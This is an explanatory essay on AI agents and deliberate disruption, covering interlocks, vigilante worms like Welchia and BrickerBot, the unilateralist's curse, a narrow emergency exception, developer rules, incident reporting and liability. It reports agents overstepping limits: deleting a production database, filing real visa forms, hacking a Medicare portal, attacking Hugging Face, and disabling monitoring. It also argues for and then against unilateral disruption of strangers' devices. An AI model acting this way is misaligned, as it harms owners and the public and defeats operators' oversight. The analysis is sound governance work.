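Suppose p₁ and p₂ are each 1 in 100. With no shared fault, both fail once in 10,000 uses. If s is 1 in 1,000, both fail about 11 times in 10,000 uses. Making the interlock ten times more reliable would only reduce that to about 10 times, so the engineers should look for the shared fault first. An interlock for an AI agent should therefore have its own sensors and not rely on the agent's account of conditions.

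Accounts of Aurora conflict on how well ordinary interlocks protect a generator. Control Global says the generator's normal protections were fully enabled, including relays that check whether it is in step. GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015) says the damage happened without such a check. GE sells protective equipment, and the official test report was not yet public when Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed* appeared. If Control Global is right, a standard interlock may not stop a deliberate attack, so operators cannot assume it would stop an agent trying to get around it.

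People also need a way to bypass an interlock for maintenance. At Chernobyl, operators could disable some protections by connecting wires to accessible terminals. Plants of the same type later began requiring two keys for this. If an agent runs tests on equipment with a similar bypass, it should not hold either key.

### How far AI controls physical equipment

Official guidance from December 2025 suggests that AI in industrial plants mostly advised people rather than controlling machinery. The US agency CISA wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. The guidance lists established and potential uses of AI by level. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes.

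Some modern controllers, the devices closest to the machinery, run small predictive models that detect faults, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state. Predictive models at the next levels up warn operators about unusual readings and forecast maintenance needs. Companies typically use large language models in their business networks, often on data copied out of the plant. The guidance doesn't include a count of installations, and after a year it may already be out of date.

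CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control environments, partly because they can invent plausible but false information and AI may respond too slowly. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They hold that humans remain responsible for physical safety.

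The guidance also calls for failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should set thresholds for this switch in advance, for example when an AI system's output falls below a safety standard. They should test AI systems first on equipment set aside for the purpose, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then in the plant.

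Manual control is a fallback only if people can still do the job. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Switching everything off isn't always safe either, because some equipment, such as a reactor, still needs cooling. Each plant needs its own safe state, and the people on duty need to practise reaching it. The guidance is voluntary, so ignoring it does not in itself break any rule.

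### Should an agent start a physical test?

The best argument for involving an agent is that it may know about hazards the staff don't. Siemens had published its warning about noise before the ING test, and a notice about the rod fault had circulated before the Chernobyl test. An agent that searched such documents might have raised either problem. It could do this while proposing or reviewing a test, without any power to start one.

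Starting the test is different, because the agent may have wrong or incomplete information about the site. Someone might have propped open a door or brought in a temporary fuel tank, which a person at the site can check for. The guidance's caution about active control also applies, since starting a test means acting on the equipment.

Human control does not guarantee safety, because people started both the Chernobyl test and the ING test. A person who only clicks "approve" adds little protection. The person who starts a physical test should have inspected the site, should understand the starting conditions, and should be free to cancel without penalty. Someone outside the test team should also be able to cancel it.

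Routine tests are a reasonable exception. Suppose engineers have designed a weekly test of a backup generator that an ordinary timer could start safely. An agent could choose the hour within an approved window, provided that independent interlocks check the conditions and can block the test. The agent would then have little more power than the timer. The agent should not be able to change the load, the duration or the interlocks.

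An agent may propose any other physical test but should not run it, however strong its case. This applies both to tests it designs under a broad mandate and to tests it thinks of by itself. Waiting for a person usually does little harm, because engineers can postpone a test. In an emergency, an agent may have to trigger a shutdown that engineers have already designed and tested for those conditions. Authority to do this should not extend to causing a failure to see what happens.

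## Disruption for a good purpose without the owner's permission

Google, Honeycomb and Idaho National Laboratory broke equipment they had the right to break. But an agent could come across a dangerous machine that belongs to a stranger, such as a hijacked camera flooding a hospital's website with traffic, and conclude that disabling it would do more good than harm. Nobody on the agent's side could approve this, because none of them has authority over the camera. Whoever wrote a 2003 computer worm apparently acted on similar reasoning. An anonymous hacker did so in 2017 and the FBI did in 2021, though only the FBI asked a court first.

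### Welchia repaired computers and clogged their networks

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. Microsoft had published a patch a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. A second worm, known as Welchia or Nachi, appeared on 18 August. It entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch.

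Most of the harm came from the traffic that infected computers sent out while searching for others to infect. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reports that Air Canada passengers in Vancouver had to check in manually, and that the worm interfered with Kentucky state computers that handled Medicaid, food stamps and child support. A director at the security company Symantec told CBS that Welchia was making it harder for many administrators to clean up after Blaster.

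The US Navy had kept Blaster out by updating its antivirus software, and was testing Microsoft's patch and about to install it. Welchia then brought web services on 50,000 of the Navy's computers to a near standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy was still vulnerable, and a malicious worm might have done worse. But Welchia's author could not tell careless owners from those that, like the Navy, were testing the patch first because earlier patches had caused problems.

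Some of the harm came from how people reacted, since officials who find an unknown program on their network have no reason to assume it was written to help. When Welchia reached the State Department, officials cut off the network used by the system that checks visa applicants for criminal records and links to terrorism. That system was not infected, but IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* reports that it was unavailable for nine hours, during which consulates could not issue visas to applicants they had not yet checked.

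Welchia did have a time limit, since it removed itself after 1 January 2004, more than four months after the damage began. The limit did not depend on how much harm the worm was doing. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, the network engineer Van Dussen (2004) estimated that owners had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines by then. Blaster outlasted Welchia, and a Microsoft manager quoted by eWeek later ranked it among the five worms that the company's removal tool found most often, though it was almost nonexistent on computers running an overhauled version of Windows.

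### BrickerBot disabled what it could not secure

In 2016, attackers used a program called Mirai to take over large numbers of cameras, modems and other internet devices, many of which still had their factory passwords. They used these networks of hijacked devices, called botnets, to flood websites with traffic. An anonymous hacker known as Janit0r responded with software that disabled vulnerable devices, which security researchers named BrickerBot. Janit0r told reporters that BrickerBot first tried to secure each device and disabled it only as a "plan B", according to Silicon UK.

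Janit0r's defence was that these devices endangered everyone else. Gizmodo quotes Janit0r as arguing that a car or power tool with a safety feature that failed nine times out of ten would be taken off the market immediately. In the farewell statement *Internet Chemotherapy*, Janit0r (2017) claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices in 13 months. An analyst writing for the security company LevelBlue considers this an exaggeration, partly because many of the devices could not be permanently disabled.

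As evidence of success, the statement cites a report by the internet company Akamai that attacks above 100 gigabits per second fell by 89% between early 2016 and early 2017. The timing fits, but other changes, such as better defences or attackers losing interest, could also have caused the drop. Janit0r also called the project a "temporary band-aid", and a new version of Mirai was spreading quickly before the project ended.

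The disruption harmed innocent people who rented modems. In April 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian provider, lost internet and telephone service, according to SC Media's *IoT malware turf war takes out innocent ISP provider*. Sierra News Online's *No Personal Data Compromised In Sierra Tel Hack* reports that the company used up its stock of 1,500 modems and tried to order 2,000 more, but the manufacturer could promise only 100 for the following week. Staff reinstalled the software on many of the old ones. Some customers waited until 22 April, 12 days after the outage, according to Loeb (2017). Janit0r says that a Mirai botnet attacked the modems first and BrickerBot followed, so it is unclear how much of the outage each caused.

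Janit0r did not know what many of the devices were for. *Internet Chemotherapy* mentions logins on some of the targeted devices that "strongly implied airports and other important facilities", and says that these raised new concerns after the disabling had begun. The number of devices disabled is also uncertain. Janit0r claims to have disabled a few hundred thousand modems at two Indian operators. In Millennium Post's *BSNL asks Net users to change password after malware attack* (2017), the chairman of one of them, BSNL, put its losses at nearly 2,000 modems, while Bose's *Was It "BrickerBot"?* gives 60,000 for BSNL. Janit0r publicly took credit for the Indian outage, fearing that India would blame China during a period of tension between the two countries.

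The statement also links BrickerBot to an outage at the Venezuelan mobile operator Movilnet in August 2017. But Capacity Media's *Fibre sabotage hits 7m customers in Venezuela* reports that Movilnet and the state-owned operator Cantv blamed cut cables. People can't weigh the harm they did against the benefit, even afterwards, if they don't know which outages they caused.

### The FBI removed malicious code under a warrant

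In early 2021, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange servers, which organisations use to run their own email, and left web shells on them. A web shell is a small program that lets an intruder send commands to a server later. Microsoft announced the attacks on 2 March, and that month Microsoft and US agencies published patches, detection tools and advice. Owners removed thousands of web shells, but hundreds remained.

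The FBI then applied for a warrant to delete the web shells. In its affidavit, published with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), the FBI argued that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to act, because the files were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill to remove them. It listed the location of each web shell and asked for 14 days of access. The FBI had tested the deletion command on its own server, where it affected no other files or services, and had briefed an outside expert. The warrant allowed FBI staff to copy and delete the listed web shells but not to copy other content or change how the servers worked.

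Owners had no chance to object. The FBI asked to delay notifying them for up to 30 days so that the hackers would not learn of the plan and alter the files first. The operation became public on 13 April, six weeks after Microsoft's announcement, and the FBI began emailing the owners or, where it had no address, their internet providers.

According to the Justice Department (2021), the operation succeeded but did not patch the original flaw or remove any other malware. The FBI deliberately did less than Welchia, which tried to repair each computer fully. This left owners exposed to new attacks, but fewer things could go wrong. The operation also did not spread by itself, so it could not reach beyond the list the judge had seen. The evidence that it caused no damage comes mainly from the government, which had an interest in making the operation look good.

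### Why someone might act anyway

Owning a camera does not give someone the right to let it attack other people. The owner may not notice that it has been hijacked, since it often still works. The people it harms did not choose it, cannot update it and usually cannot find out whose it is. Warnings do not reach everyone, as happened with both Blaster and the Exchange servers. If an agent can stop an attack on a hospital and does nothing, the patients suffer the consequences.

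Waiting can also be expensive. Suppose attackers control 100,000 cameras worth $50 each, and there is a 50% chance they will soon use the cameras in an attack that costs other people $20 million. Destroying every camera would cost $5 million and prevent an expected loss of $10 million. An agent might recognize this before any official did, and it could act within minutes.

Authorities also do not always respond. Janit0r complained that many countries had no national team for handling such threats and that large internet providers left obvious weaknesses open for months. The FBI operation took six weeks, covered only servers in the United States, and removed the web shells of just one early hacking group. Someone who watched the Exchange attacks spread in March 2021 could reasonably have thought six weeks was too long.

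Respect for ownership is not enough to defend the rule "never touch other people's property" against these arguments. Most people would excuse a passer-by who broke a car window to save a child from the heat. But the passer-by can see the child and the window, and knows that breaking the window will not disable anything else.

### What the calculation leaves out

An agent looking at a camera over the internet usually cannot tell what depends on it. In the example above, suppose that one camera in a thousand monitors something important, such as a furnace or a patient, and that losing it costs $100,000 on average. That adds 100 × $100,000 = $10 million to the harm, for a total of $15 million, so destroying the cameras is now worse than waiting. To get the right answer, the agent would need to know about those 100 cameras, which are the ones it is least likely to have information about.

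The owner would often know what a disruption would affect, or could go and look. Even so, *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017), an alert from the US government's industrial systems team, ICS-CERT, reminded organisations to analyse the impact before taking defensive measures on their own equipment. An outsider should do more analysis than the owner because they have less information.

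The outsider also has no way to restore the device. Sierra Tel ran out of modems even though it had offices, technicians and a customer list, none of which Janit0r had. An agent working from another country could not replace a modem it disabled, and it might have cut the connection the owner needed to ask for help. The benefit may not last either. F5, a network security company, points out that an owner may replace a destroyed device with one that is just as insecure.

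Finally, someone has to be accountable for the result. Sierra Tel's customers could not complain to Janit0r, who stayed anonymous and retired out of fear for their own safety. The owners of the Exchange servers could write to an agency, a judge had approved the plan, and a public record showed what it allowed. An AI agent cannot pay compensation, and its operator may not learn what it has done until a stranger complains.

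The complaint that no authority will act has also weakened since 2017. The FBI used the same court rule in a later operation against malware on home and small-office routers, described in its *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*. Phillips (2026) reports in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains* that in November US authorities removed Gootloader, malware blamed for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims, from more than 100 servers. Canada wants to go further and clear threats from private routers before anyone uses them in an attack, according to Spider's Web's *Służby legalnie włamią się do twojego routera. Tak chcą rozbroić obcy wywiad* (2026) ("The services will legally break into your router. This is how they want to disarm foreign intelligence"). An agent that finds a dangerous device can give its evidence to people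 who have these powers.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if each agent judged such cases well, a large number of agents would still cause too many disruptions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge the action's value. If they decide separately, the action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic member favors it. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a few European rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

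If each of N agents independently has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful action beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 agents each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one takes the harmful action by mistake is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The error rate p is lower for more harmful actions, because a disaster is harder to mistake for a benefit than a slightly bad idea is. Bostrom and colleagues treat each agent's estimate as the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16% chance of seeing a benefit. With four such agents, the chance that at least one takes the harmful action is about 50%.

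An agent can correct for this by asking what it should believe if it were the only one willing to act. In that case its estimate is probably the highest in the group, and so probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much extra caution this justifies when good and bad actions are equally common and their values vary about as much as the errors do. If only one agent can act, it should act on any positive estimate. If two can, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1. An AI agent rarely knows how many others are considering the same camera, so it cannot reliably calculate its threshold.

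Deferring to a vote or an existing institution is simpler. If a disruption required two of the 20 agents to agree, the chance of a wrongful one would fall from 64% to 26%. If it required a majority, the chance would be about one in two billion. Requiring unanimity would be a mistake, because if each agent had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the group would block a beneficial action 64% of the time.

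### Copies of one model

Those figures depend on the agents making independent errors. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Donelan (2003) made a similar point in *Navy Marine Corps Internet hit* about the Navy's computers, which may all have had the same software and so the same weakness.

The table compares 20 agents that each have a 5% chance of error. In the middle row, half of that chance comes from a mistake they all make together.

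| Errors | At least one agent acts | All 20 act | A majority vote wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | Almost never | About 1 in 2 billion |
| Half shared | 42% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In every row, the expected number of agents that act wrongly is one, because 20 × 5% = 1, but the errors are distributed differently. If there is only one camera to disable, identical copies are safer than independent agents, since the chance that at least one agent disables it falls from 64% to 5%. But if each copy watches a different hospital's equipment, a shared mistake would disable equipment at 20 hospitals at once, and none of those hospitals could send patients to another. This would do much more harm than 20 small outages spread over a year.

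A vote among identical copies is worth no more than one copy's opinion. An operator who wants an independent second opinion needs a person, a different kind of model or a simple program with its own data. Copies of one model differ somewhat because each sees different information and their outputs vary by chance, but agents can lose any independence they had when they communicate. This may have happened among the OpenAI agents that shared a message board before the Hugging Face intrusion.

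### Was unilateral action usually good?

Critics of the unilateralist's curse argue that people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong to do so. They write that it is unclear whether a rule against acting alone would have helped historically, and suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* overstates this as a concession that history does not support them.

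For AI agents, the objection mostly supports reporting dangers. Ellsberg gave people information and left them to decide what to do about it. An agent that reports a dangerous device to its operator, the device's owner or the authorities does the same. Whoever receives the report can ignore it if it is wrong, but an owner whose modem has been disabled has no such choice.

### Writing an emergency exception

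Many legal systems have a defence of necessity. Roughly, it can excuse a person who does limited damage to prevent a much greater and immediate harm when there is no lawful way to prevent it, such as a lost hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. A court considers the facts afterwards and can reject the excuse. This works partly because few people are ever in that position. A rule for agents would apply to thousands of copies at once, and a court's decision would come after all of them had acted. The conditions therefore have to be much narrower and, as far as possible, checkable in advance. An exception might allow an agent to interrupt a stranger's machine only if all of these hold:

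- Someone's life or health is in immediate danger, and nobody with authority over the machine can respond in time.
- The agent's operator cannot remove the danger by changing its own equipment.
- The action is a stop that the owner or manufacturer provided for emergencies, and people on site can reverse it.
- The agent acts once, on one machine, then alerts the owner and a named person at its operator and waits for instructions.
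- The operator has agreed in advance to pay for any damage.

Under the second condition, many cases would need no exception. Poulsen (2003) reports in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs* that when Welchia infected cash machines at two financial institutions, the institutions' own security systems detected the unusual traffic and cut the machines off, and staff cleaned many of them the same day. A hospital under attack can ask its internet provider to block traffic from the hijacked cameras. The cameras keep working for their owners, and the provider can remove the block if it was a mistake.

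Welchia and BrickerBot would fail this test because neither responded to an immediate danger to a particular person or used a stop the owners had provided. The FBI would also fail it, because it had time to go to a judge. An exception that covered any of the three would be too broad, since it would let an agent act without a court's approval whenever it considered the court slow.

The first condition is the most open to abuse, because the agent has to recognise the emergency. Suppose agents handle 10 million situations, of which one in a million is a real emergency, and they mistake one ordinary situation in 10,000 for an emergency. Even if they handled all 10 real emergencies correctly, they would also act on about 1,000 false ones, so about 99% of the uses of the exception would be mistakes. Attackers would make this worse by staging emergencies, because anyone who could convince an agent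 that lives were at risk could get it to disable machines.

Better judgement would reduce false alarms, but the exception is safer if false alarms do little harm. Suppose an agent in a shared warehouse sees a person caught in a neighbouring company's conveyor belt and presses the emergency stop. If each false alarm costs $2,000 in lost work, 1,000 of them cost $2 million, which is a reasonable price for responding to 10 people in danger. The same error rate would be intolerable if each false alarm cut off a town's telephones. The third condition therefore does more than the first to keep the exception from becoming a general licence, because it limits what an agent can do when it is wrong. An emergency stop can itself cause harm, as Chernobyl showed, so the exception should also exclude equipment that people cannot safely stop at once.

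This rule would sometimes forbid an action that would have saved lives. An agent might correctly believe that a hijacked machine is about to cause a disaster, but be unable to reach anyone and have no approved way to stop it. Permission to improvise would help in that case, but it would also cover agents that were equally confident and wrong, and an agent can't tell from its own perspective which case it is in.

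## What developers' rules and the law require of disruptive AI agents

Developers train AI agents on rules about disruptive actions, such as disabling a stranger's camera or restarting a database at the company using the agent. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their rules. Companies that use agents also have government guidance, most of it voluntary, and are subject to laws that mainly apply after something has gone wrong. These rules, guidance and laws cover agents in general rather than deliberate failures, but they share some norms with chaos engineering.

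### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a statement of values and priorities that it uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care before a destructive action when working without supervision, because mistakes spread further in that setting. Stopping to ask a person is usually most worth the delay just before such an action. Claude should also look for ways to reduce the delay, such as asking a question and doing other work in the meantime, or making choices that people can easily reverse.

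Claude should also avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked, since no list of prohibitions is complete. If Claude concludes it should depart from what those people want, Anthropic prefers a mild response, such as raising a concern or declining to continue, to drastic action. For example, a model that followed this rule would report a hijacked camera rather than shut it down.

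OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its core is a "chain of command", which determines whose instructions apply when those from OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the spec also covers incomplete instructions, which an agent has to fill in while controlling its effects on the real world. The October 2025 version gives the example of a user who asks for a tidier desktop and loses every file on it (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend most on its assumptions about the user's intent, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

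The same version has a more specific rule for long tasks. The agent and its user should agree on a scope of autonomy, which states what the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, and the agent stops when the timer expires unless someone renews its permission. The timer is similar to the expiry date that an approval for a chaos experiment should have.

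Both companies rely heavily on the model's own judgement. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, three months after Anthropic published the constitution, ran on a Claude model and did not pause or ask first. One failure does not show that the rule is useless, but an agent can follow it only if it recognises that an action is destructive. Neither that agent nor the one that emptied a personal website's database seems to have recognised the danger.

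### Guidance for companies that use agents

Singapore's government issued a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The official announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Following the guidance involves restricting what an agent can reach and choosing when a person must approve its next step. The government updated the framework on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

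The US guidance followed a series of accidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, but the department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the filings to the government and disclosed them publicly in October.

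The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process. The next day, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training. These mainly concern what developers do about an incident, so they add little on how an agent should plan a disruption.

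The table compares the three broader texts with the norms of chaos engineering.

| Norm | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | No counterpart | No counterpart | Not among its four parts |
| Bounded harm | Special care with destructive actions | An agreed scope and acceptable side effects | Limits on autonomy and access |
| Approval | Ask before destructive actions | Pause at agreed points | Human approval at important steps |
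| Notice | Openness with the people Claude works for | Tell the user about side effects | Information for users |
| Stop condition | Do not resist being stopped | Shutdown timer | Technical controls, no standard threshold |
| Tested restoration | Prefer reversible choices | Consider how hard effects are to reverse | Not among its four parts |
| Published review | No counterpart | No counterpart | Not among its four parts |

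The clearest omissions from the texts are hypotheses, tested restoration and published reviews. An agent could comply with all three texts and still repeat Honeycomb's 2025 cleanup, in which engineers followed written instructions that nobody had tested on a large enough system. A rehearsal gives evidence that an action is reversible, which an agent could otherwise easily assume.

Some of the matches in the table are also weak. A shutdown timer limits how long an agent works but does not respond to harm, as a stop condition does. Imoto's payment test went wrong within 90 seconds, so a 30-minute timer would have been far too slow. Telling the user about side effects does not warn the engineers on duty or the customers who might lose service.

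These gaps are partly reasonable, because the developers' rules have to cover uses as different as poetry and accounting. A company can require a hypothesis and a rehearsal in its own approval process. But outside specialised areas, such as the test attacks on live systems that EU law requires of some financial firms, a company that skips these steps may not be breaking any rule about agents.

### The Medicare breach took 83 days to report

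On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

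OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

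The email therefore came 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the incident, and at least 29 passed afterwards. If a law had required OpenAI to report within five days of documenting the incident, the Australian government would have heard by 17 August, at least 24 days sooner. The law would not have shortened the time before documentation, because that depended on OpenAI noticing what its agent was doing. A duty to report is therefore of limited use without monitoring.

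The delay does not seem to have caused much direct harm. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. But for almost three months, Services Australia did not know its portal had a flaw that someone else could have exploited. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the unauthorised access and the company's response.

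The government's own review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures, which worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident. A company should send its report to a named contact who can act on it, and say at the top that an AI agent caused the incident. An agent's operator could find the right contact before the agent starts work, as chaos engineers do when they decide in advance whom to call.

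The review recommends that Australia consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a new regulator that could penalise companies that fail to notify it quickly. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027, so these duties do not yet exist.

### Which incidents companies must report now

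Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still largely decide what, when and how to report. The EU and California already require some reports, but only above certain thresholds.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed adds reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

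The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" leaves a large gap. If an agent cut off a city's electricity for a day and engineers fully restored it, the outage might not qualify on that ground, although it could still qualify because of harm to people or property. Authorities would learn more if companies also had to report reversible disruptions, since the next disruption might be irreversible.

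The Act also sets duties for high-risk AI systems, including some that help run critical infrastructure. But The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For now, the Act's reporting duty falls mainly on the companies that build the largest models. A business whose agent deletes its production database usually doesn't have to report the deletion under the AI Act. It may have to report it under the EU's data protection law, which treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. The business generally has 72 hours to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

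California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a higher threshold in one respect. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The law separately covers models that deceive their developer to evade the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials decided the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved rather than from these reporting systems.

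None of these laws requires anything like the detailed reviews that Google, GitHub and Honeycomb have published. Regulators can learn from a confidential report, but other companies cannot use it to correct the same fault in their own systems.

### Does the research exemption cover testing?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which has led to a dispute about whether the AI Act applied. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the Act.

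Article 2(8) excludes AI research, testing and development from the Act until a company puts the system on the market or into service, but the Act still applies to testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that an agent's escape does not count as real-world testing, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. On this reading, OpenAI's test would stay outside the Act even though its isolation failed, because OpenAI intended to keep it isolated.

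Oddly, that reading would give a company that planned a test on live systems more duties than one that caused the same harm by failing to contain its agents. It also fits poorly with Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate their models for serious risks and protect them against cyberattacks, since much of this work happens before release. And the exemption would not cover further tests of a model already on the market.

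The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay inside a laboratory, where an outside authority has little to protect. It is much harder to justify once an agent enters someone else's computers, because the owner needs protection whatever the developer was trying to learn. But this is an argument about what the law should say, and a court might read the text more literally. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026).

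On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, so the Commission may soon have to take a position. Until it does, OpenAI's notification is weak evidence of what the law requires, because a company can report an incident without accepting that it had to.

### Who may be liable

An agent cannot be sued or pay compensation, so any liability falls on the people and companies behind it. The developer trains the model, and the deploying company gives the agent a task and credentials. The operator, which may be the deploying company or a contractor, supervises the agent day to day. In the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents, OpenAI filled all three roles.

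On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up profits from them. The state also alleges unfair competition and seeks civil penalties (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026).

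OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem "every major AI lab" has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This defense could help OpenAI if it shows that the company's precautions were normal for the industry. It could also hurt, because a widely known problem is easier to foresee, and Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The claims are still allegations, but the suit shows that an incident too small for California's reporting law can lead to a large legal claim.

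Responsibility is harder to divide when the three roles belong to different companies. After the PocketOS deletion, the model's developer, the maker of the coding tool, the hosting company and PocketOS could each argue that another should have prevented the loss. The car rental businesses had bought their software from PocketOS, so they would most likely complain to PocketOS, and their contracts with it would largely determine what it owed them.

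Singapore takes a similar view of deploying companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework applies even when they use agents that someone else built.

An EU product liability directive adopted in 2024 makes it easier for individuals to claim compensation from developers. It treats software as a product, so a person harmed by defective software does not have to prove that its maker was careless. Member states must apply the directive to products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers the destruction of data, but not data used for professional purposes, so it would not help a business like PocketOS recover the cost of its lost bookings.

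Approval for a deliberate failure affects who can complain about it more than who is responsible for it. A company that approves an experiment on its own servers has little ground to complain about the result, but its customers did not agree to the experiment and may still have a claim. If an agent acts without approval, its operator cannot expect to escape liability on that basis, because the operator chose to give it access. Records of tight limits and rehearsals would help show that the operator had taken reasonable care.

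### Does liability discourage candour?

Many software companies review failures without blaming individuals. Google's chapter *Postmortem Culture* explains that reviewers assume everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The reviewers ask why the system let a reasonable person cause an outage. People who expect punishment hide details, so the company repeats the mistake. Hebert's account of Honeycomb's 2025 outage follows this approach. It explains why the flawed cleanup instructions looked safe and doesn't blame the engineers who followed them.

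A court, by contrast, has to decide whether someone was at fault and what they owe, and it can use a candid review as evidence. Boone reports that California's complaint against OpenAI already cites the company's own disclosure that internal agents had disabled monitoring, and a later research report in which the company found more capable models harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that the company should publish less.

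The evidence that liability discourages companies from disclosing failures is mixed. OpenAI disclosed the monitoring failures while California was investigating it, so the threat of a lawsuit did not prevent that disclosure. OpenAI was also slow to notify Australia, even though the country had no AI-specific penalties at the time. The public record does not show whether OpenAI would have disclosed more, or sooner, without the investigation.

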